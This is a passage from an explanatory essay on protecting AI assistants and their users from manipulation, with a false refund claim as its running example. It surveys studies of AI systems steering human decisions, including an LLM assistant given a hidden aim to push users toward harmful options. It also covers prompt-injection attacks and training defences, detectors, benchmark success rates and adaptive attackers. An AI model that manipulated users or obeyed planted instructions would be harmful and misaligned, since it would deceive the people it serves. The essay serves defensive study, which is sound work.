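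The assistant should also check its trades, in case it has missed a cycle. It can refuse any trade that would leave the user with something she had before, but at a higher total cost. A dealer could get around a rule that covers only exact matches by offering a slightly worse room in hotel A, so the rule has to cover anything that is no better than an earlier holding in any respect she cares about. It should also stop the assistant from paying to keep what she already has. The rule assumes only that she doesn't want to pay for nothing.

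The assistant can also rank the whole set, either by asking the user to put all three hotels in order or by fitting a single score to each one. The Bradley-Terry model fits these scores from her choices between pairs. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A equally often, the best-fitting scores are all the same, and no swap is worth $1. If some preferences are stronger than others, the ranking can contradict the weakest one. For example, if she picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but C over A only 60% of the time, the model ranks A first and C last.

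Ranking the options assumes that she has one true order and that the conflicting answer is a mistake. If all three preferences are sincere, no order can respect them all, because every hotel loses to one of the others. The method of ranking can also determine the result, so whoever picks the method could decide which option wins. Most of the students in the 1971 experiment would have ranked many of the riskier bets higher when pricing them than when choosing between them.

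Limits on trading protect the user even if nobody discovers what she prefers. If the assistant may make at most three swaps per booking, at $1 each, she can't lose more than $3 in fees. The limit has to cover the amount as well as the number of trades, because the upfront pump can take a large sum in a single trade. A limit may keep her in her current room, so it works only if that room is tolerable, and it will sometimes block a switch she would have welcomed. It also does little to deter a dealer who can take $3 from each of a million users.

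Finally, the assistant can ask the user to resolve the conflict. It might tell her that she has preferred each hotel to one of the others, that the last three swaps would have cost $3, and that it will keep A until she decides. This assumes that she has a preference she can find on reflection, or at least that she is entitled to form one now. The student in the interview neither found nor formed one, even with an expert explaining the contradiction. Chu and Chu's subjects became consistent, but they may only have learned which answers stopped the losses.

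Trading limits are the best default because they don't require the assistant to spot the inconsistency or have a theory of what the user really wants. Asking her makes sense when the choice matters enough to justify interrupting her. If she can't decide, the assistant can keep the room she has, so she pays the dealer nothing more.

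## Manipulating the human who instructs or approves

Many of the defences so far end with the assistant asking the user to decide, for example before it pays a doubtful refund or swaps hotel rooms yet again. An adversary who can't fool the assistant can therefore try to influence the user's decision, either by writing to her or by changing what the assistant shows her. This differs from forging her approval, which fools only the assistant, because here she really does click "Pay".

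### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as open guidance through logical arguments and ethical appeals, and manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden objective, often by exploiting someone's biases or emotions. Deception means causing a false belief. A user who believes the false refund message has been deceived, but she may still reason soundly from it. Manipulation can work without any falsehood, by exploiting a weakness in her reasoning or attention.

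One useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the sender explained it. Receipts are just as convincing when a colleague says he is showing them to persuade you to pay. But a claimant who sends a request at 4:55 so that you won't have time to check it would be unlikely to succeed if he told you the reason for the timing.

This test is hard to apply to a message that is alarming but true. Suppose a claimant truthfully writes at 4:55 that his hotel will cancel his room unless the company pays by five. He is giving the user a good reason to hurry if he has only just learned of the deadline, but he is manipulating her if he held the message back all day so that she wouldn't have time to check. The message would read the same either way, so, as with true and false claims of approval, the text alone isn't enough to tell which it is.

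A flattering default is even harder to classify. A company's settings page might preselect "Experienced manager: pay small claims without asking" over "Beginner: ask me every time". Neither label states anything false. If the company secretly earns a fee on each automatic payment, the default is manipulation under Sabour and colleagues' definition. If it discloses the fee in a notice that nobody opens, its objective is no longer hidden, yet the default works as well as before. It therefore seems better to define *manipulation* as influence that depends on a person not noticing, or not thinking through, how it works on her, and to give less weight to whether the information was available somewhere.

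### Training an adversary on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for steering people's choices. It has four steps:

1. Record how people choose in an ordinary version of a task, with nobody steering them.
2. Train a neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network keeps a running summary of the choices and rewards so far.
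3. Freeze this network and train a second system, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or wins, and scores when the simulated person behaves as the adversary's designers want.
4. Use the adversary on new people. The first network now only follows each person's choices and updates its summary, which the adversary can use to pick its next move.

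The third step makes the method feasible, because an adversary needs far more practice than real people could provide. The researchers also didn't have to list any human biases, because the network learned whatever regularities people showed.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices won a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 people tested chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. Simulations showed that the adversary did this by putting rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

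The adversary worked better when it was trained against a model of people. It got the simulated humans to choose the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm.

In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common ones, which made up 90% of the total, and do nothing for the rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about each person's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more prone to errors, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert.

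The third task was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a human investor received 20 units and could share any part of them with the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenter tripled the shared amount, and the adversary chose how much to send back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than in the random condition. The method can also serve a benign goal. A second version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them in games with 155 people.

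These were artificial tasks with stakes of a few cents, and nobody controls an office worker's day as completely as the adversary controlled the squares. But an assistant controls the order in which the user sees refund claims, and a company that logs her clicks already has the data for the first step. People also seem less vulnerable than machines to at least one kind of manipulation. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that altered images can sway human judgement but affect machines far more.

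### Assistants with a hidden aim

Language models can steer people through conversation, with no special training. Sabour and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 233 people took advice from an assistant built on GPT-4o. Each person considered three imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as a weight-loss medicine, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a cheap product that might not exist. People rated all four options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

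One group had a neutral assistant, told to act for the user's benefit. The second group's assistant had a hidden aim of steering the user toward one harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
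| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Moves to a harmful option include those from another harmful option. The paper's abstract gives different purchase figures for two of the groups, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the assistant with a hidden aim. Those figures would still leave a wide gap between the two groups.

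Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of people whose assistant had a hidden aim but no list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list. The list therefore seems to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to manipulate people. That slightly overstates the case, because even the assistant without the list had the person's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. Still, anyone could write a prompt containing all of this. The trial is weaker in that nobody was spending their own money, and people may be more careful when they are.

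An adversary may be able to change only the explanation that comes with an AI system's answer, for instance through software that rewrites text on its way to the user. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an adversary of this kind who wants people to trust the system's wrong answers. They varied the explanations' type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, then compared people's trust in wrong answers that had these explanations with their trust under ordinary, benign ones.

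More than 200 participants reported nearly the same trust in both cases. The most effective false explanations imitated an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the field. Participants trusted explanations much less when the style didn't match the subject, so they weren't simply believing everything. They were most vulnerable on harder tasks and on factual subjects such as medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law, where a reader can follow the logic. However, a person who reports trusting an answer might still check it before acting on it, for example before sending money.

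### Out-arguing debate champions

An AI system may also influence people by ordinary argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a stance on a British policy question from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the question by text, typically for about 14 minutes.

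The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

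The speed and length of the AI's replies seem to explain most of its lead. The AI averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the persuaders, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

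Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Giving someone many reasons is persuasion, but an adversary can use the same method to deceive her if she can't tell which reasons are true.

In a further experiment with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control conversation, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence.

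When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople or negotiators might do better than the experts they tested. The fading offers little protection in the case of a refund, because the claimant only needs the user to stay persuaded until she approves it.

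### Approval by habit

Often the claimant doesn't need to persuade her. If the assistant asks her to approve dozens of legitimate refunds a day, she may stop reading the requests, and the approval prompt then only appears to protect her.

A company can't use the share of requests a user approves to tell whether she reads them. Suppose the assistant asks for approval of 1,000 refund claims, 10 of which are false. A careful user who spots eight of the false claims approves 992 requests, or 99.2%. A user who never reads the requests approves 100% and lets through ten false claims instead of two. The company needs to know how often users approve requests they should refuse, which it could measure by mixing in harmless false claims as tests.

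The task with the rare shapes gives a rough measurement of this kind. Each person saw 315 shapes that called for a key press and 35 that did not. Wrong presses and missed presses together averaged 9.5, so on average people wrongly pressed the key for at most 27% of the rare shapes, or at most 33% when the adversary chose the order. These averages leave out anyone who made 32 or more errors. The comparison with refunds is loose, because people can recognise a shape quickly without reading, whereas a false refund can look just like an honest one. People who have to read may make mistakes more often, though they also have more time.

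According to *Position*, the 2025 paper on human factors in attacks on AI systems, users check a system's work less carefully once it has been right on the first few tasks. They also accept suggestions with little scrutiny when a task seems low-risk, and tend to follow the system when time is short. But after a few conspicuous errors they stop relying on it, which protects them from later attacks. In the paper's simulations, more frequent attacks therefore didn't always do more damage, and a few well-timed attacks could be more harmful. The simulated users followed the researchers' own model of trust, so this is a hypothesis about real people. If it is right, a patient fraudster would wait until the user has approved many honest claims in a row.

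### Wei Dai's two problems

In all these cases the user makes a bad decision by standards she still holds. If she clicks "Pay" in a hurry, the payment breaks a limit she would state if asked calmly. If an adversary changed her values instead, she would sincerely approve of the result, and there would be no such limit to appeal to. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has described two problems of this kind. He draws an analogy with adversarial examples and suspects that human values, like learned systems, work sensibly only in a small range of situations.

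An AI system that is trying to help may corrupt its user's values by accident. It could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or offer them entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. If a user asks for help with a moral question, it might give an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that searches for whatever the user will like most is, in effect, also searching for cases where the user's judgement fails. Asking the user for guidance doesn't fully solve this, because the way the system asks may influence the answer.

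The second problem is that other people's AI systems may corrupt her values on purpose. Dai argues that this is easier to do than to prevent. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new value, so an AI system can learn by trial and error what works. But a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and has no comparably simple test. She could keep her values safe by blocking all outside messages, but she would also stop learning from other people. That loss is small if she is already certain of her values and large if she is still unsure.

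The experiments fit the first half of this argument. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary to maximise a simple score, and a persuader can measure success on a 0-to-100 scale, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The experiments don't show that anyone can permanently corrupt a person's values, because they measured small choices and policy opinions, and the opinions mostly drifted back.

The main objection is that people have no fixed values to corrupt. A person judges things by her values, so if they change, she judges by the new ones. Unless morality is objective, nothing outside her values makes the old ones correct. In a completely unfamiliar situation, she might have no preference at all, and someone who then persuades her to form one may have changed only her beliefs about the facts.

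Dai replies that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values that a person learned in familiar situations, or can support with reasons, seem more truly hers than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting her brain. He also suggests that people apply their values to a mental picture of the world rather than the world itself. In an alien situation, that picture can fail and leave nothing sensible to apply the values to. He admits he has no formal account of this.

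A simpler reply is that most people already object to being changed in certain ways, such as by addiction or lies. An AI system can respect that objection even if none of a person's values are permanent. This is probably enough to justify a rule against manipulation, but it doesn't settle which honest arguments should change that person's mind.

Some of Dai's readers were more optimistic, because people can use explicit reasoning to notice when a quick judgement is wrong. Dai accepts that this often works against human manipulators, with exceptions such as cults, but doubts that it would work against a far more powerful search for persuasive errors.

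### Checks that the adversary doesn't control

The user can confirm a request through a second channel, one that the adversary doesn't control. For example, she might call the department head on the number in the company directory instead of the one in the message. The call exposes a false claim of approval and interrupts any panic. It helps much less if the adversary has talked her into wanting to make an unwise payment, because the facts she checks may all be true.

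Delay gives the user time to think. *Position* cites research in which people given longer to decide could verify an AI system's suggestions and were more accurate. The AI also lost its lead over the debaters when researchers limited its speed, but they limited the length of its messages too, so the slower pace may not fully explain the result. A company could hold every first payment to a new account for a day. However, someone who really had to pay by five o'clock to keep his room would lose it, and the wait doesn't help if the user approves the payment out of habit the next morning.

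A prompt that shows the consequences of a payment, such as "Send $400 to an account you have never paid; you can't get it back", gives her something to judge, unless it repeats the sender's lie. The findings of Fan and colleagues suggest that this text should come from the payment software's own records, because an explanation written by the model can make a wrong answer look trustworthy. If the software hasn't verified the department head's approval, the prompt shouldn't present it as fact. This is an inference from their results, since the researchers didn't set out to test payment prompts.

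Asking less often may also keep her attentive. Suppose the assistant can match 950 of the 1,000 refunds to bookings in the company's own records, and asks only about the other 50. If all ten false claims are among those, one request in five is false instead of one in 100, and she has good reason to read each one. If a false claim does match a booking, the assistant would approve it without asking her, so the company has to trust its records.

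### The European bans

The EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The second covers systems that distort people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the company didn't intend these effects. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

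The first ban could plausibly apply to a shop whose assistant steered customers to a nonexistent medicine. If the assistant talked them into a fitness tracker slightly over their budget, a regulator might struggle to show significant harm. The second ban could protect people under financial strain. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, unemployed people tended to make worse purchase decisions than those with full-time jobs, although the difference could be due to chance. But this ban wouldn't cover a user who approves claims unread because she is busy before nine o'clock, since being in a hurry isn't a listed vulnerability.

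These bans should matter most to companies that sell or run AI systems in Europe and have money to lose. They will do little to stop an anonymous fraudster who uses a language model to write an alarming email and sends it just before the end of the workday.

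## Training models to resist manipulation

The false refund email reaches the assistant before the user sees any request for approval, so developers also try to make the model itself harder to fool. Most of this training is against prompt injection. A developer can plant instructions in thousands of simulated emails and web pages, and a program can check whether the model obeyed them. Exercises that test whether the model can tell if a claimant really had approval are much harder to build.

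### Ranking the sources of instructions

*Instruction ranking* trains the model to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The company's standing instructions usually rank first, followed by the user's messages and then tool results, such as emails.

The developer needs training examples where the sources agree as well as examples where they conflict. For agreement, she can take a request such as "summarise my mail in French, as a table" and split it, so that the company's instructions ask for tables and the user asks for the rest. The model learns to give an answer that satisfies both. For conflict, she adds an email that tells the assistant to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The model learns to write the same summary it would have written without that instruction. A model trained only on conflicts might learn to ignore all lower-priority sources, including the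 user's harmless request for French.

This training relies on the attack being an order whose source the model can identify. The refund message contains no order, only a claim that the refund was approved. If the user has told the assistant to pay approved refunds, ranking the sources doesn't help it decide whether that claim is true.

Ranking instructions works best when a user openly tries to override the company's rules. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of these direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The gap probably exists because an agent can refuse a user who asks it to break a rule, but it needs to use what its tools return, such as email, to do its work.

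### Learning from pairs of answers

SecAlign, the method behind one of the models Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, trains a model on pairs of answers. The developer takes an ordinary task, such as summarising a document, and plants an unrelated instruction in the document. The good answer does the user's task, and the bad answer obeys the planted instruction. No rater has to compare the answers, because the developer knows which instruction she planted.

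SecAlign then applies direct preference optimisation to these pairs. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π<sub>0</sub> the probability that it gave before this training began. The method calculates a margin

*m* = ln(π(good) / π<sub>0</sub>(good)) − ln(π(bad) / π<sub>0</sub>(bad))

and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

−ln(1 / (1 + exp(−β*m*)))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the good answer. At the start of training, *m* is 0, so this probability is 50%. If training doubles the chance of the good answer and halves the chance of the bad one, *m* becomes ln 4, and with β at 1 the probability rises to 80%. Training on good answers alone would not directly teach the model what to avoid.

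The method assumes that the attack sits in a part of the input marked as data, and that obeying it produces a visibly different answer from doing the user's task. When an email gives a false reason for sending a reply the user might have wanted, the reply doesn't clearly fall into either category. This may partly explain why the SecAlign model sent more unauthorised replies than ordinary Llama.

### Attacks invented during training

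A developer can also train the model on simulated tasks with reinforcement learning. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic planted injections in simulated web pages and rewarded the model for recognising and refusing them, even when they looked authoritative or urgent.

Training a model to resist manipulation requires a supply of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models. The attacker earns a reward for finding text that makes a defending model misbehave. Developers then train the defender on those attacks while trying to preserve its ability to finish legitimate tasks. This resembles the min-max training used for image classifiers, except that a language model searches for the worst case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company scaled up this approach for GPT-6 Astra,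 its flagship model of September 2026.

The approach assumes that the automated attacker finds the kinds of attack that real adversaries will use, but a large number of successful attacks doesn't guarantee that. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH ran two published attack tools against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection and then tried three new attacks on both versions. In the worst case, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other.

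A difference of eight tasks could be partly chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Their own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it.

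That check addresses a common side effect, in which an agent rewarded only for avoiding attacks learns to stop work whenever something looks suspicious. The Qwen model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE, up slightly from 61.86% before.

### Detectors around the model

A *detector* is a separate classifier that looks for attacks while the model works. Most detectors scan text before the model acts on it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's Prompt Shields among several commercial defences. Other detectors examine the action the model is about to take.

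Detectors of planted text can miss forged records and plausible claims of authority, because these often look like honest text. Even a detector that recognises attacks well can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 emails in 100,000 are attacks, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 1% of honest mail. It flags about 1,000 honest emails along with the nine attacks, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the assistant asks the user about every flag, she will soon stop reading the questions.

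An assistant that discards whatever the detector flags may lose information it needs. In a test reported by Help Net Security, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of its tasks while under attack.

Anthropic combines two detectors in a setting called *auto mode*. One flags suspicious tool results and the other blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, 1% would get through. But an adversary who can test her messages against the product will look for ones that both detectors miss, so the real share may be higher.

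Detectors have improved a great deal. In an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

### What developers have measured

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the company released in July. Anthropic ran the model on a benchmark of 1,130 fixed attacks from Gray Swan, whose new scenarios build on its public competition. Single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for Opus 4.8, the model it replaced. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%:

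| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include such safeguards, so the difference could only have helped its rivals. But the ranking of the models depends on which attacks are used. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, indirect attacks succeeded 2.94% of the time against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. This is the reverse of their order in the table.

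GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks much better than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for Sol, so failures fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan also tested Astra, with its safeguards on, against 1,810 fixed attacks. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol, only a threefold improvement. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's test counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts 15. Still, some of Astra's resistance may be specific to GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI trained it against.

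Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% either, because the scores come from different benchmarks. The larger benchmark includes newer attacks, and Sol scored 27.0% on it but 20.0% on the smaller one.

In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of models from different developers on the same tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, but the article gives no separate figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it also does private evaluations for AI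 developers. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company takes its attacks from public competitions and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

Anthropic also ran tests that it describes as adaptive. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting:

| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with detectors | Scenarios where Opus 5 failed, alone and with detectors |
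|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

The widely reported result that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios comes from the last row, and it holds only with auto mode on. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, or 15 when the model didn't reason first. Auto mode's detectors made an even bigger difference to Mythos 5, reducing the number of scenarios in which it failed from 71 to none.

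Newer models aren't always more robust. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 5.9% against Mythos Preview on a browser test without safeguards, while Anthropic reports 29.7% against its successor, Mythos 5, on the same test. Developers therefore have to test each new model rather than assume it is as resistant as the last.

### How attempts add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. All *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is

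1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the success rate would be 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

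The attempts therefore weren't independent events with the same chance of success. The simplest explanation is that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and succeed on 7.5% of attempts in the rest. Single attempts then succeed 4.7% of the time on average, and the formula gives success rates of 34% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100, very close to the measured rates.

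Other mixtures would fit about as well, including some where attacks on the resistant scenarios would succeed after thousands of attempts. But with any such mixture, the average doesn't show which scenarios are vulnerable. An adversary who can choose her target will pick a weak scenario, and after 100 attempts, each with a 7.5% chance of success, she is almost certain to succeed at least once. A company whose assistant does only tasks from the resistant group may be much safer than the average suggests.

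In tests of Opus 5 on a computer screen, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attacks worked. An older model, Opus 4.6, was more broadly vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that a single attack against it on a computer screen worked 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain long before that.

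A low rate is worth more if failed attempts are risky for the attacker. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of getting her caught, after which she has to stop. Her chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

This is about 50% when *p* is 4.7%, but only 4% when *p* is 0.2%. If she faced no risk of being caught, she would eventually succeed in both cases. Reducing the success rate and detecting failed attempts therefore work much better together than either does alone.

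Zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 2.3% of such scenarios being vulnerable within 10 attempts. That bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, which they aren't, because adversaries choose scenarios that work.

### Attackers who revise their attacks

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks can't show how well it resists an attacker who adapts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to the published defences they were testing and defeated most of them. They tested both prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts a user writes to get past a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed test sets.

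Tests labelled adaptive can also differ in how much the attacker adapts. In the coding test, Anthropic tested Opus 5 with Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better. In other ways the test was harsher than real life, because the attacker knew the scenarios and had 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the product they attack, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

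Results from PIPETTE give a rough idea of how much attackers gain by adapting. According to Help Net Security, ready-made attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against agents trained with it. Attackers that revised their attacks over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the difference isn't due to adaptation alone.

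A similar gap appears when hostile users can keep talking to a model. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests on 15 models. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single messages to 24.7% over several turns for GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Three of Amazon's models did better over several turns, so single-message scores don't reliably predict multi-turn results. The prompts seem to have come from the user rather than from planted text, so the study is only indirect evidence about injection.

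An adaptive attacker outside Anthropic has also tested auto mode in Claude Code. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that a commissioned test found no successful attacks, but that a researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

### Could training solve the problem?

Optimists think that models are learning what an injection is and that the remaining failures will keep shrinking. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, reflects this view, though the article notes that the zero depends on auto mode. Opus 5 came out about two months after Opus 4.8, and its failure rate on its own was about one-eighth as high when browsing and less than one-twelfth as high in the other two settings. Few human assistants would wire money because a web page told them to, even though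 they also have no parser that separates instructions from data.

The pessimistic view is that a low attack success rate in testing does not guarantee that a model will resist new attacks. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text, but it does not rule out an attack the way a parameterised query does. Retrained versions of KataGo kept losing to new adversaries, which supports this view. Anthropic wrote that the 1% attack success rate in its earlier browser results was still a meaningful risk, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

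For a developer deciding what to build, the pessimists currently have the better argument. The zero result comes from the product's maker and covers one setting, and a targeted attack succeeded against Claude Code despite the zero result in commissioned testing. The optimists could still be right about the trend, and further tests could help settle that.

The most useful evidence would be how much effort attackers need to succeed for the first time. In a test, independent attackers could have full knowledge of the model and its detectors, a growing budget and a free choice of technique. If training is solving the problem, the effort needed should rise steeply from one model to the next, and new techniques should fail without further training. If developers are only fixing known weaknesses, each model will resist the old attacks but fall to new ones with about as much effort as before. Attack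 success rates on a fixed benchmark can fall in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

If *N* independent attack attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*N*, so supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success. Even then, the claim would apply only to attackers like those in the test. Reports of attacks on real users would be a helpful check, provided companies look for attacks that leave no sign in the agent's reply.

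Tests should also cover cases where no attacker has planted instructions. OpenAI placed Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where every task could be completed safely. On its own, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a written policy on when to ask the user, which OpenAI's products include by default, Astra's rate was 4.3%.

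## Limiting what a deceived system can do

Even a well-trained model will sometimes be fooled by the false refund message, so a designer also has to decide how much damage it can do. David C advises companies to reduce the impact of prompt injection rather than expect a cure. He suggests imagining that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can, and he wants the main safeguards to be ordinary software that limits the system's actions. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks a language model may be the wrong choice.

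Suppose a company's AI assistant can pay claims of up to $50,000, and 1% of false claims fool it. A claimant who falsely asks for the maximum gains $500 per message on average. The company can cut this to $50 by making the assistant ten times harder to fool or by lowering the limit to $5,000. But the claimant can improve her chances of fooling the assistant by revising her message or sending more of them, while she can't change a limit that the payment software enforces. If the limit applies to the whole month's payments, she can't get more than $5,000 that month, however many messages she sends.

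### Least privilege

*Least privilege* is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. If a user asks for a summary of her mail, the assistant needs to read mail but not send it or make payments, so the surrounding software can withhold the tools for sending and paying. The assistant then cannot make a payment even if the refund message deceives it.

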